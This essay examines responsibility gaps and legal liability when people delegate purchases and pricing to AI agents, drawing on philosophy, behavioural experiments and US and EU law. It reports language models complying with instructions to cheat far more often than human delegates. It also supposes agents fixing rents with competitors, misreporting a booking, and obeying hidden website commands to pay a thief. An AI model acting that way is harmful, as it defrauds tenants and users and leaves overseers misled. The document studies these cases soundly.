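The first premise fits how we assign responsibility for accidents with ordinary objects. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode and the user could not have controlled the explosion.

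To support the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where people want to go. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and that a system which learns this way has to make mistakes. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times would fall, but it could not have used that proof to predict this wait.

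Matthias says little about the third premise, since he is mainly concerned with the people around the machine. Robert Sparrow gave a reason for it in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, arguing that it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, we don't blame the technician when the vehicle falls into a hole. Society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. But he worries that learning machines will make such cases so common that they threaten the consistency of our moral rules.

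A milder version of the argument is easier to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as claiming that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. On this reading, delegation could reduce someone's responsibility without removing it.

AI agents are harder to predict than the lift. The model behind a shopping agent usually stays the same between releases, so its maker can test the version that people will use. But nobody can predict a neural network's choices by reading its internal numbers, and an open instruction such as "book us a family holiday" leaves many choices to the agent.

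### Testing the argument on a holiday and on rents

When the agent booked the $5,000 holiday for the wrong weekend, the parent may have approved the flights with the dates on the screen. If so, they had the relevant facts and could have said no, so the second premise is false. If the parent approved the whole trip in advance, they could not have predicted that the agent would choose that weekend, but they could have predicted that it might get a date wrong and told it to ask before booking anything nonrefundable.

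Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends on what a person has to foresee. We don't normally require them to foresee the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he could not know which child would step into the road. Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that knowing how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But we blame surgeons for operating carelessly even though they cannot guarantee that an operation will succeed.

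The third premise is more convincing. Matthias mentions two ideas of responsibility: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, and being a proper target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. An AI agent can produce an explanation and even an apology, although the explanation may not describe what caused the booking. The family could also resent the agent, but the agent has no reputation or money of its own to lose and no reason to care about their resentment.

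Matthias also assumes that we need learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as exploring planets. But nobody needs an agent to plan a holiday, so the decision to delegate is more clearly the family's own.

Suppose a landlord with 200 flats tells an agent to maximise rent. The agent starts exchanging planned rents with competing landlords' agents, which is illegal, and tenants across the city pay more. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real rental algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its marketing described it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

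A large landlord who told an agent to maximise rent should have realised that it might agree prices with competitors, because this is one of the oldest ways to raise prices and the instruction didn't rule it out. The landlord could say that nobody told the agent to break the law, but that is a better excuse for someone who owns one flat, bought a popular pricing tool and used it as instructed.

The two cases also differ in who suffers. The family risked its own money, while the landlord profited from a risk to tenants who never agreed to it. This gives the landlord a stronger duty to be careful. Even a careful landlord would have no good moral claim to keep the extra rent after learning where it came from.

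### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

The most obvious reply to Matthias is that people are responsible for deciding to use the machine. A drunk driver may have had little control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, though he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did.

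Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, takes this reply much further. He argues that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. He concludes that an AI agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and that the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. But he adds that negligence by someone in the chain could change how blame is divided.

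The power to refuse a service, however, gives users fairly little control. A family can accept an agent's help without learning about the provider's deal with a hotel. Even if they had known, they could only have declined the service, while the provider could have done a lot about the deal.

This reply is also hard to defend when delegating was reasonable. Suppose 1,000 families use an agent after checking that it gets the dates wrong on only one trip in a hundred. About ten will end up with the wrong weekend. Those ten families did exactly what the other 990 did, so if they are responsible only for choosing to delegate, they deserve no more blame than the others. Either all 1,000 were slightly careless or the ten were unlucky. Either way, the choice to delegate doesn't fully account for the feeling that someone should answer for a ruined holiday.

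### Sharing responsibility and taking it

Another reply is that the responsibility belongs to a group. Developers trained the model, a provider wrote its hidden instructions, a seller made an offer and a user gave it a task. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which existed long before computers. Burgess compares it to working out who is responsible for what a company or an aircraft's flight system does.

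If 500 small landlords use the same pricing tool, perhaps none could have raised rents across the city alone. Each may have been a little careless in not asking how the tool worked, but 500 small lapses don't obviously add up to the blame that seems right for a citywide overcharge. The provider, however, could see all 500 accounts, and knew or could have found out what information its agents were exchanging. In groups like this, someone often has much more control than the individual user.

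Two people can also each be fully responsible for the same act, as when one hires the other to commit a murder. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount that they divide between them, so a landlord who hopes that an agent will break the law doesn't become less guilty because the provider hoped so too.

People can also take responsibility for something that was not their fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Similarly, the parent who used the agent might apologise to the family and spend the evening trying to change the flights, even if using the agent had been sensible. A provider could promise in advance to answer for its agent's mistakes. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a similar proposal for autonomous weapons,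 in which a high-ranking person would accept responsibility before the weapons were used.

Promises to accept responsibility for an agent's actions give victims someone to turn to, but they don't make anyone deserve blame. Their value also depends on who makes them. A company could pay a junior employee to accept responsibility for everything its agents do, which would protect the company more than the victims.

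### Gaps that may not matter

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new technology. John Danaher argued in 2022 that we should sometimes welcome such a gap. Some choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody, and letting a machine decide could spare people the severe suffering that making these choices can cause.

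The holiday's missing luggage allowance is a harmless case of another kind. The family is annoyed and may have to pay for a suitcase, but it isn't clear that anyone has to be to blame. In the rent case, however, tenants who learn that nobody is to blame for an illegal overcharge may reasonably suspect that somebody arranged things that way.

These replies leave few cases where Matthias's conclusion holds. In a true responsibility gap, the user had good reason to delegate, the maker tested the agent properly, and nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, yet blame still seems fitting. But once we know that everyone took proper care, the case looks much like the vehicle on Mars, and the wish to blame someone may be a mistake. Such gaps probably exist, but in many of the cases people call gaps, they have not yet looked closely at who could have done what. Victims may still be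 owed compensation as a matter of liability.

### The moral crumple zone

When people do want someone to blame, they may pick the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the controls takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

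One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in charge of a confusing situation, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that focusing on those errors drew attention away from how the automation had shaped the pilots' task and left them to deal with its failure.

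An approval button can create a crumple zone in shopping, where the user takes the blame for the system's failure. The provider can point out that the parent approved every booking. It is fair to blame the parent for booking the wrong weekend, because the dates were on the screen, but their approval is a poor reason to blame them for the choice of hotel, because the screen didn't show the better ones.

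The problem is worse at work. If the landlord pays a clerk to approve 400 rents an hour, the clerk has nine seconds for each and cannot see what the agents have told one another. The limits of human attention alone would make this check nearly worthless, yet the clerk's name is on every approval. Matthias thought that requiring human checks would defeat the purpose of many learning machines, because people use them where no suitable human is available. Companies can meet such a requirement and still use the machines by appointing someone who cannot check much.

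### How much others blame a delegator

Economists have studied blame by letting people pay to punish one another. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students into groups of four. The first player had 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. This player could choose a fair division, with five points for each person, or an unfair one, with nine for each of the first two players and one for each of the others, or could let the second player choose between the two. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

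The table shows the average number of points that the receivers took away after an unfair division. The last row comes from a separate version, in which the first player could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division.

| Who chose the unfair division | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
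| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

First players avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating to another person. Many seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. It earned an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for dividing the points fairly and 4.73 for dividing them unfairly. When groups played ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

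Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of how much each player raised the probability of the unfair division. Based on players' actual choices, that probability was about 39% before anyone had chosen. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. The first player therefore caused about one point of the 61-point increase, or 2% of it. The receivers aimed about a quarter of the punishment at the first player, which is much more than that 2% share.

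This measure may predict blame fairly well, but it would be a poor standard for how much blame people deserve. It compares each choice with what people usually do, so a wrong counts for less when it is common. It also makes the players' shares add up to 100%, and the example of the hired murderer shows that this is a mistake.

The die version is relevant to AI agents because an agent resembles both the die and the second player. Like a die, it is unaffected by blame, but it chooses an option based on that option's features, as a person does. Bartling and Fischbacher assume that chance cannot be responsible, which would leave a player who delegates to a die with all the responsibility. Receivers still punished those players by less than the 4.64 points they deducted from players in the same version who chose the unfair division themselves.

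Direct evidence on delegating to machines is mixed. Hüholt and Szech (2026) review several experiments in *Trusting machines with morality*. Feier and colleagues (2021) found that people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine instead of a human. But Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people rewarded decision-makers less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that participants treated a partner who had chosen to let a language model decide about as well as one whose decision had been randomly assigned to the model. Participants also generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly. Delegating to an AI agent may therefore reduce the blame its user receives, but nobody has shown that it does so as reliably as delegating to another person.

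### How responsible delegators feel

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People who hired agents tended to choose those who would share the least. Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires the agent feels less responsible because someone else decided, and the agent feels that they are only following orders.

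This explanation needs some changes if the agent is an AI, which has no such feelings to soothe, but the human's side of it might still apply. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which then made the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

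Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous types were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI. This suggests that the AI made keeping the money easier for people who would normally have felt bad about it, and didn't simply attract people who wanted to be mean. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to use it. In this report's terms, ChatGPT seems to have executed the decision more than it made it, which would mean that people felt relief even though they delegated very little.

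Hüholt and Szech removed the selfish motive by using a choice that didn't affect anyone's earnings. Participants chose between a $5 donation that would give one child a mosquito net and a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A supplements. The researchers paid out one in ten of the donations. Some participants could instead let another participant's choice decide, and others could let an AI decide.

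In the first study, with 800 mainly student participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In a second study, with larger and more representative German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. On a five-point scale, delegators rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower than people who decided for themselves, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger for those who delegated to the AI. This is only a correlation, and people who feel less responsible to begin with may be more willing to delegate.

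The second study also compared real donations with imaginary ones. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7% when the donation was real, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases.

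Hüholt and Szech think people talked themselves into believing in the AI because they wanted to be rid of the decision. The reasons participants gave in the first study fit this explanation. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better, although the researchers had told them almost nothing about it. Only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. In fact, the AI was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made their own choice.

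A more innocent explanation, however, is that participants may reasonably have thought researchers would not let an AI direct real donations unless it was fairly good at it. The difference in ratings was also small, and only 27 people in the first study delegated to another person, so the percentages for their reasons are rough.

People seem to judge themselves more gently than others when an AI shares in the wrongdoing. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned an AI more responsibility for a joint wrong when they had taken part in it themselves than when someone else had. A landlord's sincere feeling that the agent fixed the rents is therefore poor evidence that he played no part.

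### Cheating through a machine

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people would cheat more if they could leave the details to a machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and the rest had to instruct a simple program to report for them.

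| What participants had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Report the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Write a rule for what the machine should report after each number | About 75% |
| Choose honest or dishonest examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction makes this easier to avoid. For example, someone who turns the dial towards profit does not have to write "report a six when the die shows a one".

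The last figure in the table exaggerates the difference somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But participants were not choosing at random, since between a third and a half of the dishonest ones chose the setting for maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when the researchers measured how much people cheated instead of sorting them into groups.

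Vagueness cannot fully explain the drop in honesty, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out the false reports. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps writing a lie for a machine to report feels different from telling the lie oneself.

The most useful result for the responsibility-gap argument comes from a separate group whom the researchers asked to predict what the machine would do after training on each set of examples. Their most common answers were right. Participants who chose the dishonest examples probably also knew what would happen, and they could easily have chosen the honest ones, so they had the control and foresight that Matthias requires. Giving a vague instruction may have made them feel better, but it did not make them much less responsible than those who wrote the lie out in full. The same applies to a landlord who tells an agent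 to "maximise rent" and hopes not to find out how it does so.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that participants cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. In this game, unlike the die game, participants benefited from one another's cooperation.

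### Delegates that seldom refuse

A principal who wants a human delegate to cheat has to find one who will cooperate. To see whether AI removes this obstacle, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die game in ordinary language, for both a human and a machine. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. The researchers then gave the instructions to four language models and to 975 people, whom they paid extra for complying.

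The human and machine delegates both nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Many of the humans refused and reported honestly, even though it cost them money.

The pattern was similar in a second game, where people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human delegates obeyed about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, while the models obeyed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. In the tax game, people also asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human delegates to, telling machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for humans.

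Warnings helped, but general ones worked less well than the researchers had hoped. The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's own instructions that flatly prohibited false reports. Developers can't realistically write one for every kind of cheating. The four models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may refuse more often, although GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

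If the landlord had asked a human manager to call competitors and agree on rents, the manager might have refused, or at least asked whether it was legal. Such objections protect tenants, as well as landlords who have not thought about the law. A landlord who replaces the manager with an agent that seldom objects loses this safeguard, and so has more reason to think about an instruction before giving it.

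Some people would rather not have the safeguard. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a delegate after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They could hardly claim that they had no way to predict the next false report, because they had seen the delegate's record.

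## Who bears the loss in law when an agent decides badly?

Under present law, the family would probably bear most of the loss from the $5,000 holiday. The airline and the hotel could hold them to the bookings, and the bank could treat the payments as authorised. A claim against the provider would be difficult because the family lost only money. Older rules on contracts, payments and negligence still apply when an AI agent makes the decision, and they tend to leave a loss with whoever has already paid. Wagman writes that no rule decides who pays when an agent keeps to its spending limit but departs from its mandate, but this is true only of rules specific to AI agents.

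A family would usually complain to the airline first, then to the bank and finally to the provider.

### The contract with the airline

The parent might argue that there was no contract, because a program chose the flights and nobody in the family read the terms. That argument would fail in most of the United States. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Massachusetts's version of the main rule, the General Court's *Section 14*, lets two parties' programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the Act's official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The commentary treats the program as a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs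 that would learn and rewrite their own instructions, but left the courts to adapt the rule to them.

Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some mistakes. If the parent types the wrong date into the airline's booking program, and the program offers no chance to correct it, the parent can cancel by promptly reporting the mistake and returning the tickets unused. But this right covers only errors that a person makes while dealing with someone else's program. It does not apply if the family's own agent gets the date wrong, so someone who uses an agent can have less protection than someone who books directly.

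Another part of section 10 might help in future. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. The commentary gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer changes the order to 1,000. An airline could agree to compare each booking with the dates in the customer's signed mandate, and if it skipped the comparison, the family would have a good argument for cancelling. Without such an agreement, they must rely on the general law of mistake. They would usually have to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or that the airline had reason to know of the error, and an airline has no reason to suspect an error when it sells four seats for a weekend in June.

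The family's best remedy may be a US Department of Transportation rule that isn't specific to AI. It requires airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, if they book directly and at least a week before departure. A parent who reads the confirmation that evening could therefore recover the full price of many "nonrefundable" tickets.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

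The missing bags are a harder case because the airline's agent proposed the change and may have exploited a weakness in the family's agent. Courts normally ask what the other party knew about a mistake, but no person at the airline knew the conversation was taking place.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. The exchange's system then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether at the best price available. B2C2's program was offering to sell one ether for ten bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback so the software would always have a number to work with. In 13 trades, B2C2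 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court considered what their programmers knew. It asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, so a trader who noticed a fault and kept the program running could not claim ignorance. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the prices.

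This test is difficult to apply to an airline's AI agent. Its engineers may have told it only to increase profit, and it may have learned on its own that other agents overlook baggage terms. In that case, nobody planned the trick when building the agent. But the airline may later see in its records that agents accept the cheaper fare far more often than people do. If it then leaves its agent running, the Singapore court's approach would let a judge count that knowledge against the airline. The family would still have to obtain the records, and the Singapore decision does not bind American courts.

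In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting that deals with unexpected actions more directly. Under it, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, this. The rule suits AI agents better than asking what a programmer had in mind, but it applies only in countries that enact it. It might well prevent reliance on the ten-bitcoin price, but the airline could still hold the family to a flight on the wrong weekend, because it has no way of knowing that they did not expect the booking.

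### A seller that has refused agents

An agent may also buy from a shop that has forbidden agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant could log in to customers' accounts and place orders for them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that using it violated Amazon's terms. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported Perplexity's reply that Amazon objected because agents cannot see its advertising.

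On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, because Amazon had not authorised the access and its customers' permission could not override that. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order a week later, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

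On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had done so with Perplexity's assistant. However advanced the assistant was, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges did not weigh the two permissions against each other. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon tried again and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

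The March reasoning can therefore no longer be relied on for the hacking law, but merchants can still refuse agents in other ways. The judges expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Perplexity was protected because the user was the legal actor, and a user who sends an agent into a shop that bans agents may be breaking a contract with the shop. If the shop then closed the user's account or refused a return, the user would have to argue about the terms.

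Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case in McCarthy's post, points out that courts could treat a provider as the actor if it does enough to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, even though the brokers operated the software themselves.

### Was the payment authorised?

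If the airline refuses a refund, the parent may ask the bank to reverse the charge. Banks and card companies bear most losses from theft, so who bears this loss depends largely on whether a payment the agent should not have made counts as unauthorised.

Regulation E sets the American rules for debit cards and bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. But the definition excludes payments by someone the consumer gave the card to, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or colleague use the card is liable for the full amount, even if that person spends more than the consumer agreed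 to.

This would hurt the family even if they had signed an instruction with the right dates. The bank could argue that the agent is a tool and that the family therefore made the payment themselves. If a court instead decided that the provider had made the payment, the bank could reply that the family had given the provider the card. The record of the mandate would prove that the agent disobeyed, but the bank would owe nothing in either case.

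Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use does not count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Cardholders can separately dispute a charge for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the agent had accepted a fare with checked bags and the airline then charged for them, but not with the weekend, because the airline supplied the seats that the agent ordered. Wagman notes that OpenAI's terms leave deliveries and returns to the merchant and preserve these dispute rights, but the rights do not clearly cover an agent's bad judgement.

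An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated something to a genuine agent, but the result was outside what the user meant to allow. According to the article, the user, merchant, payment company and provider will probably each have a plausible story and only part of the evidence. Misauthorized and unauthorised payments can also overlap. If a dishonest website hides a command that makes the agent pay a thief, the family has a much better case for calling the payment unauthorised, because they gave the card to the provider, not the thief, though the bank's records might look the same as for an ordinary purchase.

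European law places more of the burden of proof on the bank. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, the bank's record of the card's use is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For most online payments, the bank must use a security check that ties the payer's approval to a particular amount and payee, so an agent that buys without asking each time has to fit within an exception.

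The directive also lets payers recover some payments they approved in advance. They have eight weeks to reclaim a payment made through a merchant if the original authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and other circumstances. If the agent had used a hotel's open authorisation to run up a €3,000 bill for a family that usually spends €900, the family's claim might succeed. The rule covers only the amount charged, so the family could not use it to recover a reasonable price paid for a hotel forty minutes from the beach.

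### Making the provider pay

The family has a contract with the provider, but the provider wrote it. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024, for example, limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. For someone paying $200 a month, that would be up to $2,400, which might cover the flights. A user of a free agent could recover at most $100. To recover anything, the family would first have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and providers generally promise access to a service without guaranteeing that its choices will be good.

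EU consumers have somewhat stronger rights. A directive on digital services requires a service to have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, and an agent that ignores clearly stated dates may fall short. The consumer can ask the provider to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract. But these remedies cover only the subscription, and the directive leaves compensation for other losses, such as the cost of the flights, to each country's law.

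In the well-known case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although another page of the airline's website said the discount could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

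The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave information and bought nothing, so the case better supports a claim against the airline in the holiday example than one against the provider. If the airline's agent had said that the fare included bags, the airline could hardly deny responsibility for the statement. But if the family's agent had reported, "I booked the weekend you asked for," and the parent had believed it and let the 24 hours for cancelling pass, the claim against the provider would look rather like Moffatt's, because the family would have lost money by relying on a careless statement.

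A claim that the provider built or tested the agent carelessly would face another obstacle. American courts usually refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. They make exceptions, notably for some negligent statements and professional services. The rule prevents one mistake from leading to unlimited claims by people who lost business because of it, but it also protects a provider whose agent has cost its own user $2,000.

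California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't create a new right to compensation, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was partly at fault. A provider might therefore argue that the family's instruction was too vague. Because the statute also covers users, a landlord whose agent fixed rents could not argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted by itself.

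The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems more promising at first. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complicated cases, courts can presume some of what the claimant would struggle to prove.

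Yet the directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from such damage, but the recitals exclude claims for purely financial loss. The directive could apply if an agent ordered the wrong part for a gas boiler and the house burned down. It would not cover flights booked for the wrong weekend, a bad hotel or an overpriced advertising campaign, and delegating economic decisions mostly causes losses of this kind.

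The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. It would have helped some claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. This might have made claims for financial loss easier to prove in countries that allow them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

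### What the law of agency would add

If a human travel agent had booked the wrong weekend, the family could have claimed the loss from the agent for disobeying an instruction. An AI agent cannot owe a duty to follow instructions, because it cannot consent to the duty or be sued for breaking it. The American Law Institute's commentary on agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Ninth Circuit and the commentary on the 1999 Act do.

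Courts or legislators could nevertheless borrow some of the rules, such as the distinction between actual and apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. A human agent told to book a flight for 12 June has no actual authority to book one for 19 June. But if the family had introduced the agent to the airline as the person who arranges their travel, the agent's apparent authority would bind them to the booking.

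This rule would protect the airline less as mandates become easier to read. If the family's signed instruction states the dates and the airline's system receives it with the order, the airline can hardly claim it reasonably believed that the agent could book a different weekend. The family might then not be bound by the contract. But merchants might come to prefer receiving only a price limit, because they can rely on an order more safely when they know less about what the customer wants. The rule would work better if it required merchants to check instructions they could easily have received.

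Agency law would also punish disloyalty, which is very hard to do through contract or payment law. In Riedl and Desai's example, where the provider has a deal with a more expensive seller, the user loses only $25, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. A duty of loyalty would require the provider to disclose the deal and get the user's consent. If it did not, it could also have to hand over the commission, even if the user had lost nothing.

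To impose these duties, a court would have to treat the provider, rather than the software, as the agent. A provider is a legal person and can consent, but its terms may state that it only supplies a tool, and it cannot know about each purchase as a human travel agent would. The law already goes further in some fields. The American securities regulator treats robo-advisers as investment advisers, who owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and a provider whose AI agent chose investments for a fee would probably owe the same duty. Wagman wants enforceable standards for consumer agents too, covering whose interests they serve, how providers disclose paid influence, and how someone independent can verify that the agent followed the mandate. She argues that these standards should be in place before providers start earning money from merchants, because users will not be able to see the conflict of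 interest.

### Proposals for sharing the loss

The simplest proposal is to leave the loss with the user, which is close to what the law does now. Burgess argues for a version of this in which users who accept a service's terms become responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. He admits that people often accept terms with little thought. A user who asks an agent to book a family holiday knows best what the family wants, but usually can't see how the agent ranked the hotels or who paid for a higher place.

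If providers had to pay, they would have a reason to improve their agents, and they could spread the cost over millions of subscriptions. They might also refuse vague instructions or ask so many questions that the agent saved little time. The Mondaq article points out that commerce would slow down if merchants had to investigate every buyer's instructions. This is a good argument for sparing merchants, but it is weaker when their own agent proposed the worse terms. A payment network could refund users quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. However, it usually sees only the amount, the seller and the card, so it has little evidence of what the user asked for.

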